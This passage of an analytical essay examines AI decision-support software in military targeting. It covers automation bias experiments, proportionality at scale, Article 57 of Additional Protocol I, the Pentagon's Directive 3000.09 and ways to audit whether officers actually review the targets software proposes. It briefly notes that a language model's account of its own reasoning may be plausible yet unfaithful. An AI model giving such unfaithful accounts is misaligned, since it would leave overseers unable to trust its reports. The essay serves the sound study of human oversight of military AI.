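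The proportionality rule applies to each attack separately and prohibits it if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. In a hypothetical case, 100 proportionate strikes that each kill two civilians would cause 200 deaths. If software finds 5,000 targets of the same kind, striking them all would cause 10,000 deaths, and each strike would be as lawful as before. Nobody approving a single strike has to consider whether 10,000 deaths are too many.

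Shereshevsky describes this argument as theoretical, not based on empirical findings. Whether it holds in a particular war depends on what was limiting the attacks. An army can't strike more targets than it has found, has weapons for, or is willing to strike, so the smallest of these numbers is the limit. Suppose an army has found 100 targets, has weapons for 1,000 and is willing to strike 600. Software that finds 5,000 targets would raise the number of strikes from 100 to 600. If the army had weapons for only 120, the same software would add 20 strikes.

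In Gaza the number of known targets does seem to have been a limit. The Guardian reported in December 2023 that the Israeli air force had repeatedly run out of targets in earlier campaigns, and that the military had set up a special division to solve the problem. Kochavi's figures also support this. This is the best evidence for the argument, since an air force that has run out of targets can do more damage if it then receives 100 more a day.

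A strong objection to blaming targeting software for wartime destruction is that armies have caused great destruction without it. In March 1945, American bombers burned about 40 square kilometres of Tokyo in one night without a list of individual targets. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American-led coalition dropped more than 29,000 bombs and missiles in about a month, long before Maven existed. An army that wants to destroy a great deal can attack whole areas or use weaker evidence. If it would do that without the software, then software that finds specific military targets might even reduce the harm, by letting commanders attack a launcher in an open field instead of one beside a block of flats. Shereshevsky accepts that it is an open question whether armies in bitter urban wars would cause much less destruction without the software.

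The three limits also affect one another. A steady supply of targets can change how many attacks commanders want, particularly if their superiors measure success by the number of strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many potentially valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. According to 72news, the Pentagon reported on the Iran war mostly in numbers, including the 13,000 targets. A commander judged by such numbers may find it hard to explain why he left 400 approved targets alone, which he would not have to do if they had never been found.

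Shereshevsky and Shany suggest tightening the rule on proportionality. One version would presume that a strike planned with such software was illegal if it harmed more than a fixed number of civilians. Another would allow a strike that harms civilians only if the target has high value. Shereshevsky recognises that people would disagree about which targets have high value, and that a defender might respond by hiding more fighters among civilians. An army could also avoid the stricter rule by having an officer put his own name to a target that software had found.

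The Gaza war doesn't allow a direct test of how the software affects the number of targets an army attacks, because in October 2023 the Israeli military expanded its use of these systems, loosened its limits on civilian deaths and took on the aim of destroying Hamas, all within a few weeks. Such a test would compare the number of targets attacked before and after an army adopted the software, while its orders and aims stayed the same.

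## What helps operators exercise judgement, and what do the rules require?

An army that wants its officers to question targeting software can change what appears on the screen, how it trains them, how many targets it gives them or what it forbids. Researchers have tested several of these changes, though mostly with civilian participants. The law of war requires attackers to verify their targets, but outsiders can rarely check whether an approval involved any judgement.

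### Deciding before the software does

A designer could hide the software's label, such as "mobile radar", until the officer has examined the photograph and recorded an answer. The West Point cadets and Holbrook's participants also answered before getting advice. Neither experiment included a group that got the advice first, so the results don't show how much the order matters.

Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI system, either seeing its advice from the start or recording provisional findings first. Those who recorded findings first were less likely to agree with the system, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Answering first seems to have made them more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad.

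People also dislike this kind of help. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI system's advice. In some versions, they had to answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it. Participants accepted wrong advice less often in these versions than when the system just explained its advice, but they gave the worst ratings to the versions that worked best. An army that chooses its software based on users' preferences could therefore end up with a version that does less to stop them from accepting wrong advice.

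An unaided first look also takes time. If each one takes five minutes, 1,000 targets need about 83 hours of work, which would occupy ten or eleven people for an eight-hour shift. A headquarters could reserve the measure for attacks near civilians. An air defence crew with a minute to decide could hardly use it.

### Uncertainty, age and explanations

Users can't tell from an overall accuracy figure whether to trust the advice in front of them. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots fly a simulator with an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its confidence level at each moment. The second group stalled less often and was more likely to reverse an initial response that wasn't working.

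The targeting equivalent would be to show the lorry's 0.62 for "mobile radar" next to its 0.30 for "fuel tanker". But if nobody has checked the scores against results, a high score could do more harm than a label with no score. Military users seem to take some notice of information about reliability, since the West Point cadets gave more weight to an adviser that the researchers described as extensively tested.

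Age is easier to display, because the software usually has the date of each photograph and signal. The case for showing it rests mainly on inference from accidents such as Minab, where the database entry was years out of date. The date shown has to be the date of the evidence for the label. If a clerk corrected the spelling of a site's name yesterday, an entry marked "updated yesterday" could make a ten-year-old judgement about the site's use look recent. Every extra figure also takes up space and attention, and an officer who sees a warning on every target may stop reading the warnings.

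Explanations can correct unjustified distrust or add to overtrust. In the Israeli experiment, more detail removed officers' preference for human analysts, and either effect could explain this. In experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), 731 people solved mazes with an AI system that sometimes gave the wrong route. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made a hard answer quick to verify, but did little when checking them took as much work as solving the maze. By this reasoning, a button that opens the original photograph would help an officer more than a paragraph explaining the program's confidence level.

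### Second checks, training and caseloads

A second reviewer helps if they can find something the first one couldn't. In May 1999, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because intelligence officers had mistaken it for a Yugoslav military supply office. Staff checked the target against databases of protected buildings, but those still listed the embassy at its old address. A proper second check would use a different source, and the reviewer wouldn't know the first reviewer's answer. It may also require another flight over the site, which takes an aircraft away from other work.

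Training can expose operators to deliberate failures of the systems they rely on. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) had 24 students run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Students who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training later checked it more thoroughly than those who had seen only correct ones, but they still didn't check everything they should have. The panel that reviewed the Patriot shootdowns also wanted better training, though there is little public evidence of the results.

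The effect of one training session may not last through months of correct advice from a targeting system. Airport security partly addresses this problem with software that inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage, so that screeners keep seeing threats. A targeting cell could do the same with false targets, as long as its software reliably removed them before anyone could fire. Running a separate exercise is safer, but the operators know that it is an exercise.

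Written warnings help operators less. Kahn and colleagues describe the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, in which the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023 the company recalled two million cars for a software update that made the alerts more prominent and could suspend the steering feature if a driver kept ignoring the road. The update came with notes that drivers could skip, and regulators opened a new investigation four months later. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards that would require people to show they understand a system's limits before using it.

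The evidence for limiting caseloads is indirect. Experiments have found that people rely more on automated advice when their workload is heavy, but none involved targeting staff or tested a limit on caseloads. A limit of 16 targets per eight-hour shift would leave 30 minutes for each. If the software proposed more targets than that, the commander would have to find more reviewers or leave some targets alone, and some of those might be launchers that fire the next day. Reviewers also might not use the time a limit gave them. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name may have had hours available.

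### Software that withholds the weapon

Canada's Authority Pathway for Weapon Engagement automates checks before a strike. It takes the operator through the required steps, such as identifying the target, locating civilians and friendly forces, and estimating collateral damage. It also calculates whether the strike would comply with the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement and standard procedures. The operator cannot release the weapon until every step is complete.

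Unlike most of these measures, the Canadian software has been tested with military users. In a large international exercise, one operator controlled several unmanned vehicles in the air, on the ground, at sea and under water, using technology from four countries. Military participants ranked the software among the three main strengths of the combined command system. They considered it the most trustworthy of the new technologies and said it relieved the operator of a lot of stress.

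These are opinions about the software, and they don't show whether it stopped any bad strikes. The praise could even be a warning sign, because an operator who trusts a program's legal advice and feels relaxed may think less about whether the attack is lawful. The program can prevent someone from skipping the damage estimate, but a strike on a school might still pass every step if the database lists the school as a barracks. A crew under attack could also be killed because its weapon is locked. The designers could add an override, but the lock would soon be pointless if crews used the override every day.

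### What the law asks of someone who relies on software

The main legal duties are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must not launch a disproportionate attack. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but both accept a duty under customary law to take feasible precautions.

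Britain and several other countries interpret "feasible" as what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones, so the duty has no fixed review time. If a missile is approaching, a ship's crew may have done everything feasible in 20 seconds. An officer probably hasn't done everything feasible if they don't open a recent photograph, one click away, before approving an attack on a house that will still be there tomorrow.

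Article 57 doesn't forbid relying on a machine, any more than it forbids relying on a scout. If tests show that a program distinguishes ambulances from troop carriers better than people can, a commander might even have a duty to use it. But the test conditions have to match those of the attack.

The protocol also requires attackers who are in doubt to presume that a person is a civilian, and that a building normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, is not in military use. But this protects people only if somebody has a doubt. A screen that shows "military facility" without its date, or "mobile radar" without the tanker, may give an officer no reason to doubt.

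In *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000), a committee of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal considered who was responsible for the bombing of the Chinese embassy. It called the duty to do everything feasible "high but not absolute", and wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence. But it recommended against holding the aircrew responsible for being given the wrong target, or senior leaders criminally responsible for wrong information from another agency. The precedent is discouraging for anyone who expects criminal law to deter database errors, because each person may have acted reasonably on the information they received.

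Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that lawyers have paid too little attention to advisory software. Drawing on reports about Israel's systems, they argue that such software now helps identify, select and nominate targets, and can limit people's role in legally significant decisions or even exclude them. If so, an army that reviews only the final approval may overlook the earlier stage when it should have taken precautions.

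### Control and judgement

Diplomats and campaigners often ask for "meaningful human control" of weapons. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither phrase has an agreed definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgement depends on the circumstances.

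Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a definition of meaningful human control in 2015. Under their definition, people should make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to judge whether the attack is lawful. Designers should also have tested the weapon, and armies should have trained its users, well enough for the users to control it effectively.

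An operator can exercise judgement without having control, or have control without exercising judgement. A commander who studies an empty stretch of sea for an hour and then launches a munition that nobody can recall has exercised a good deal of judgement, but she has no control after the launch. An officer who can stop every strike but approves each one without looking has control and exercises no judgement.

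American policy allows the commander's kind of attack if the weapon passes the required reviews. The directive does not require a human in the loop. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", which may describe the department's practice so far.

The directive's categories can also be hard to apply when a target changes after an operator selects it. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. In Just Security's example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then search for single tanks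 that might have belonged to the formation. If they do, they are searching for any tank nearby, although the operator selected a particular formation.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the directive to November 2012 and its latest revision to January 2023. An official at the U.S. Department of Defense called that revision "a clarification, not a major change". President Trump ordered another revision on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September to finish it and called for annual reviews afterwards. In late November the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version. The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor and correct a system, but doesn't define human judgement.

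NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revised targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The doctrine describes systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and suggests that the speed of future wars may require complete autonomy. It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human control. The Pentagon responded that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The response and the doctrine could both be accurate, since the response describes current practice and the doctrine is about the future.

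Congress may define the standard more precisely. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. Systems would have to let people supervise and stop them, provide adequate data for monitoring, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. NOTUS objects that the bill doesn't specify what human judgement would look like. Both accounts are fair, because the draft sets requirements for the system but not for how the operator uses it. The House committee's version was less specific, and it was uncertain whether the Senate text would pass Congress.

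### Leaving out the software that advises

Even a precise definition in the directive might not have applied to Maven. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They argue that such software shapes the choice before a person comes to make it, and so they reject the assumption behind the exclusion, that the software preserves human judgement because a person still decides.

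Suppose a program nominates a building, an officer approves it, and a missile flies to the coordinates. The missile didn't select the building, so reviewing the missile under the directive would not show how often the program makes mistakes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to require a named person in the chain of command who is accountable for each such attack, careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage, readable logs, and a legal review of the software as a "means or method of warfare".

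The repeated review they demand would take a lot of staff time. For 400 targets a day, four ten-minute reviews of each would take about 267 hours, the work of 33 or 34 people on eight-hour shifts. A named person could also be blamed for a threshold somebody else had set, unless the logs covered the people who set thresholds too. If the logs include a language model's account of its own reasoning, that account may be plausible but leave out what influenced the answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways partly anticipate this by suggesting that the Pentagon buy only systems whose reasoning records are faithful, but engineers would need a way to test that.

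There is a case for keeping the directive narrow, since the law of war and the rules of engagement apply whatever software an officer uses. A rule covering every program that informs a strike would also cover maps and spreadsheets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's proposal mostly avoids this problem because it covers only systems that generate targets or recommend lethal force. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that the directive was designed to adapt to new technology. He cared less about changes to it than about a law that would guarantee people a central role in decisions to use force.

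### The international texts

The United States launched the 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which covers military AI in general, including software that only advises. Countries that endorse it agree that they should train people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is voluntary, and it treats automation bias mainly as a training problem, although the experiments suggest that workload and access to the underlying evidence matter at least as much.

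The UN expert group's 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining the rival terms "judgement" and "control". It listed reducing operators' automation bias among the safeguards states should adopt, but it concerned autonomous weapons. It would generally not cover an officer who approves a list of targets from a decision-support system, because the weapon does not select the target.

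Many governments hoped the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons would turn this work into treaty negotiations, but it ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to do so. According to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026), the conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

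Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. The Red Cross cited a UN General Assembly committee resolution from October, in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. More states therefore support an instrument than support a binding one. A News notes that existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons.

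### Can anyone check?

Article 57 does not require anyone to record how long an officer looked at a target or which files he opened. Software could record both automatically, but each measure has a weakness.

| Record | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time between opening a case and approving it | That an officer couldn't have watched the whole video | Whether he was paying attention |
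| Files opened, and in what order | That he approved a target before looking at the photograph | Whether he understood what he saw |
| Age of the evidence on the screen | That an approval relied on old information | Errors in new information |
| Share of targets rejected | Possible automatic approval, if the error rate is known | Whether he rejected the right ones |
| Planted false targets caught | How often reviewers notice errors of that kind | Errors that nobody thought to plant |

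Rejection rates are particularly easy to misread. Suppose an officer has approved 200 targets in a row. If 5% of proposals are wrong and a careful reviewer catches half of those, that reviewer would have only a 0.6% chance of rejecting none of the 200, so the officer's record would be strong evidence of careless approval. But if only 0.5% of proposals are wrong, the same reviewer would have about a 61% chance of rejecting none. A high rejection rate also proves little, since an officer ordered to reject one target in 20 could choose them at random.

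Planted errors solve part of this problem, because the organisers know the right answers, but estimating a reviewer's detection rate precisely takes many of these errors. If a reviewer catches eight of ten, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from 44% to 97%. If they catch 80 of 100, it narrows to between 71% and 87%. Organisers would also have to include sound targets, or a reviewer could score perfectly by rejecting everything.

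Officers will adapt to whatever their superiors measure. If the minimum review time is 60 seconds, some will open a file and wait. If the software counts opened photographs, they may open every photograph without looking at it. Auditors could prevent some of this by combining several records and by asking a second team to review a random sample of past approvals without knowing the original decisions.

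The incident database proposed in the Senate draft could provide useful evidence because it would include the near misses that accident inquiries leave out. Records of a system's data and logic would not show what the reviewer did, so the database would also need to record the reviewer's actions. Few outsiders could see these records in wartime, but an inspector with security clearance could examine them and publish summary statistics, such as the median review time and the share of planted errors that reviewers caught, without revealing any target.

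Paperwork can also push people towards approval. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order on getting counter-drone equipment to American units faster. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation and send it to a task force. The order doesn't change the rules for using the equipment or approving strikes. But the same requirement in a targeting cell would make refusing a target more work than approving it. Asking for a short reason for either decision would remove that imbalance.

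### When slower review costs lives

Under the same order, commanders must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the equipment. Soldiers have a serious argument that delay can kill people just as a mistaken strike can, because a missile launcher can fire or drive away while an officer checks a photograph.

Suppose 5% of reported launchers are really something else, and each mistaken strike kills four civilians. A ten-minute review catches 60% of the mistakes, so it prevents an average of 0.12 deaths per target. But if a real launcher has a 2% chance of firing during those ten minutes and would kill ten people, the delay leads to an average of 0.19 deaths per target. On these invented figures, the review leads to more deaths than it prevents. If 20% of the reports were wrong, it would prevent 0.48 deaths per target and lead to 0.16.

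Commanders can make this comparison only if someone has measured how often the reports are wrong, which is another reason to test the software. The answer also depends on the target. A building will still be there after a ten-minute check, so an army can reserve its fastest procedures for mobile launchers and incoming missiles.

Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, accepts that Western armies can't keep their present form of oversight and also target at machine speed. He wants governments to redesign oversight, decide now which judgements must stay human, and use the same technology to improve the checks. For example, a program could search for signs that a building is a school while an officer considers the strike. This might make the review better without making it longer, but it would also give the officer another automated answer to trust.

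Summers adds that lawfulness is only part of a targeting decision. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike may still split a coalition or turn a village against the troops who depend on it for intelligence. No fixed rule determines whether the force should carry out a lawful strike, so using software to apply the law faster isn't enough to decide it.
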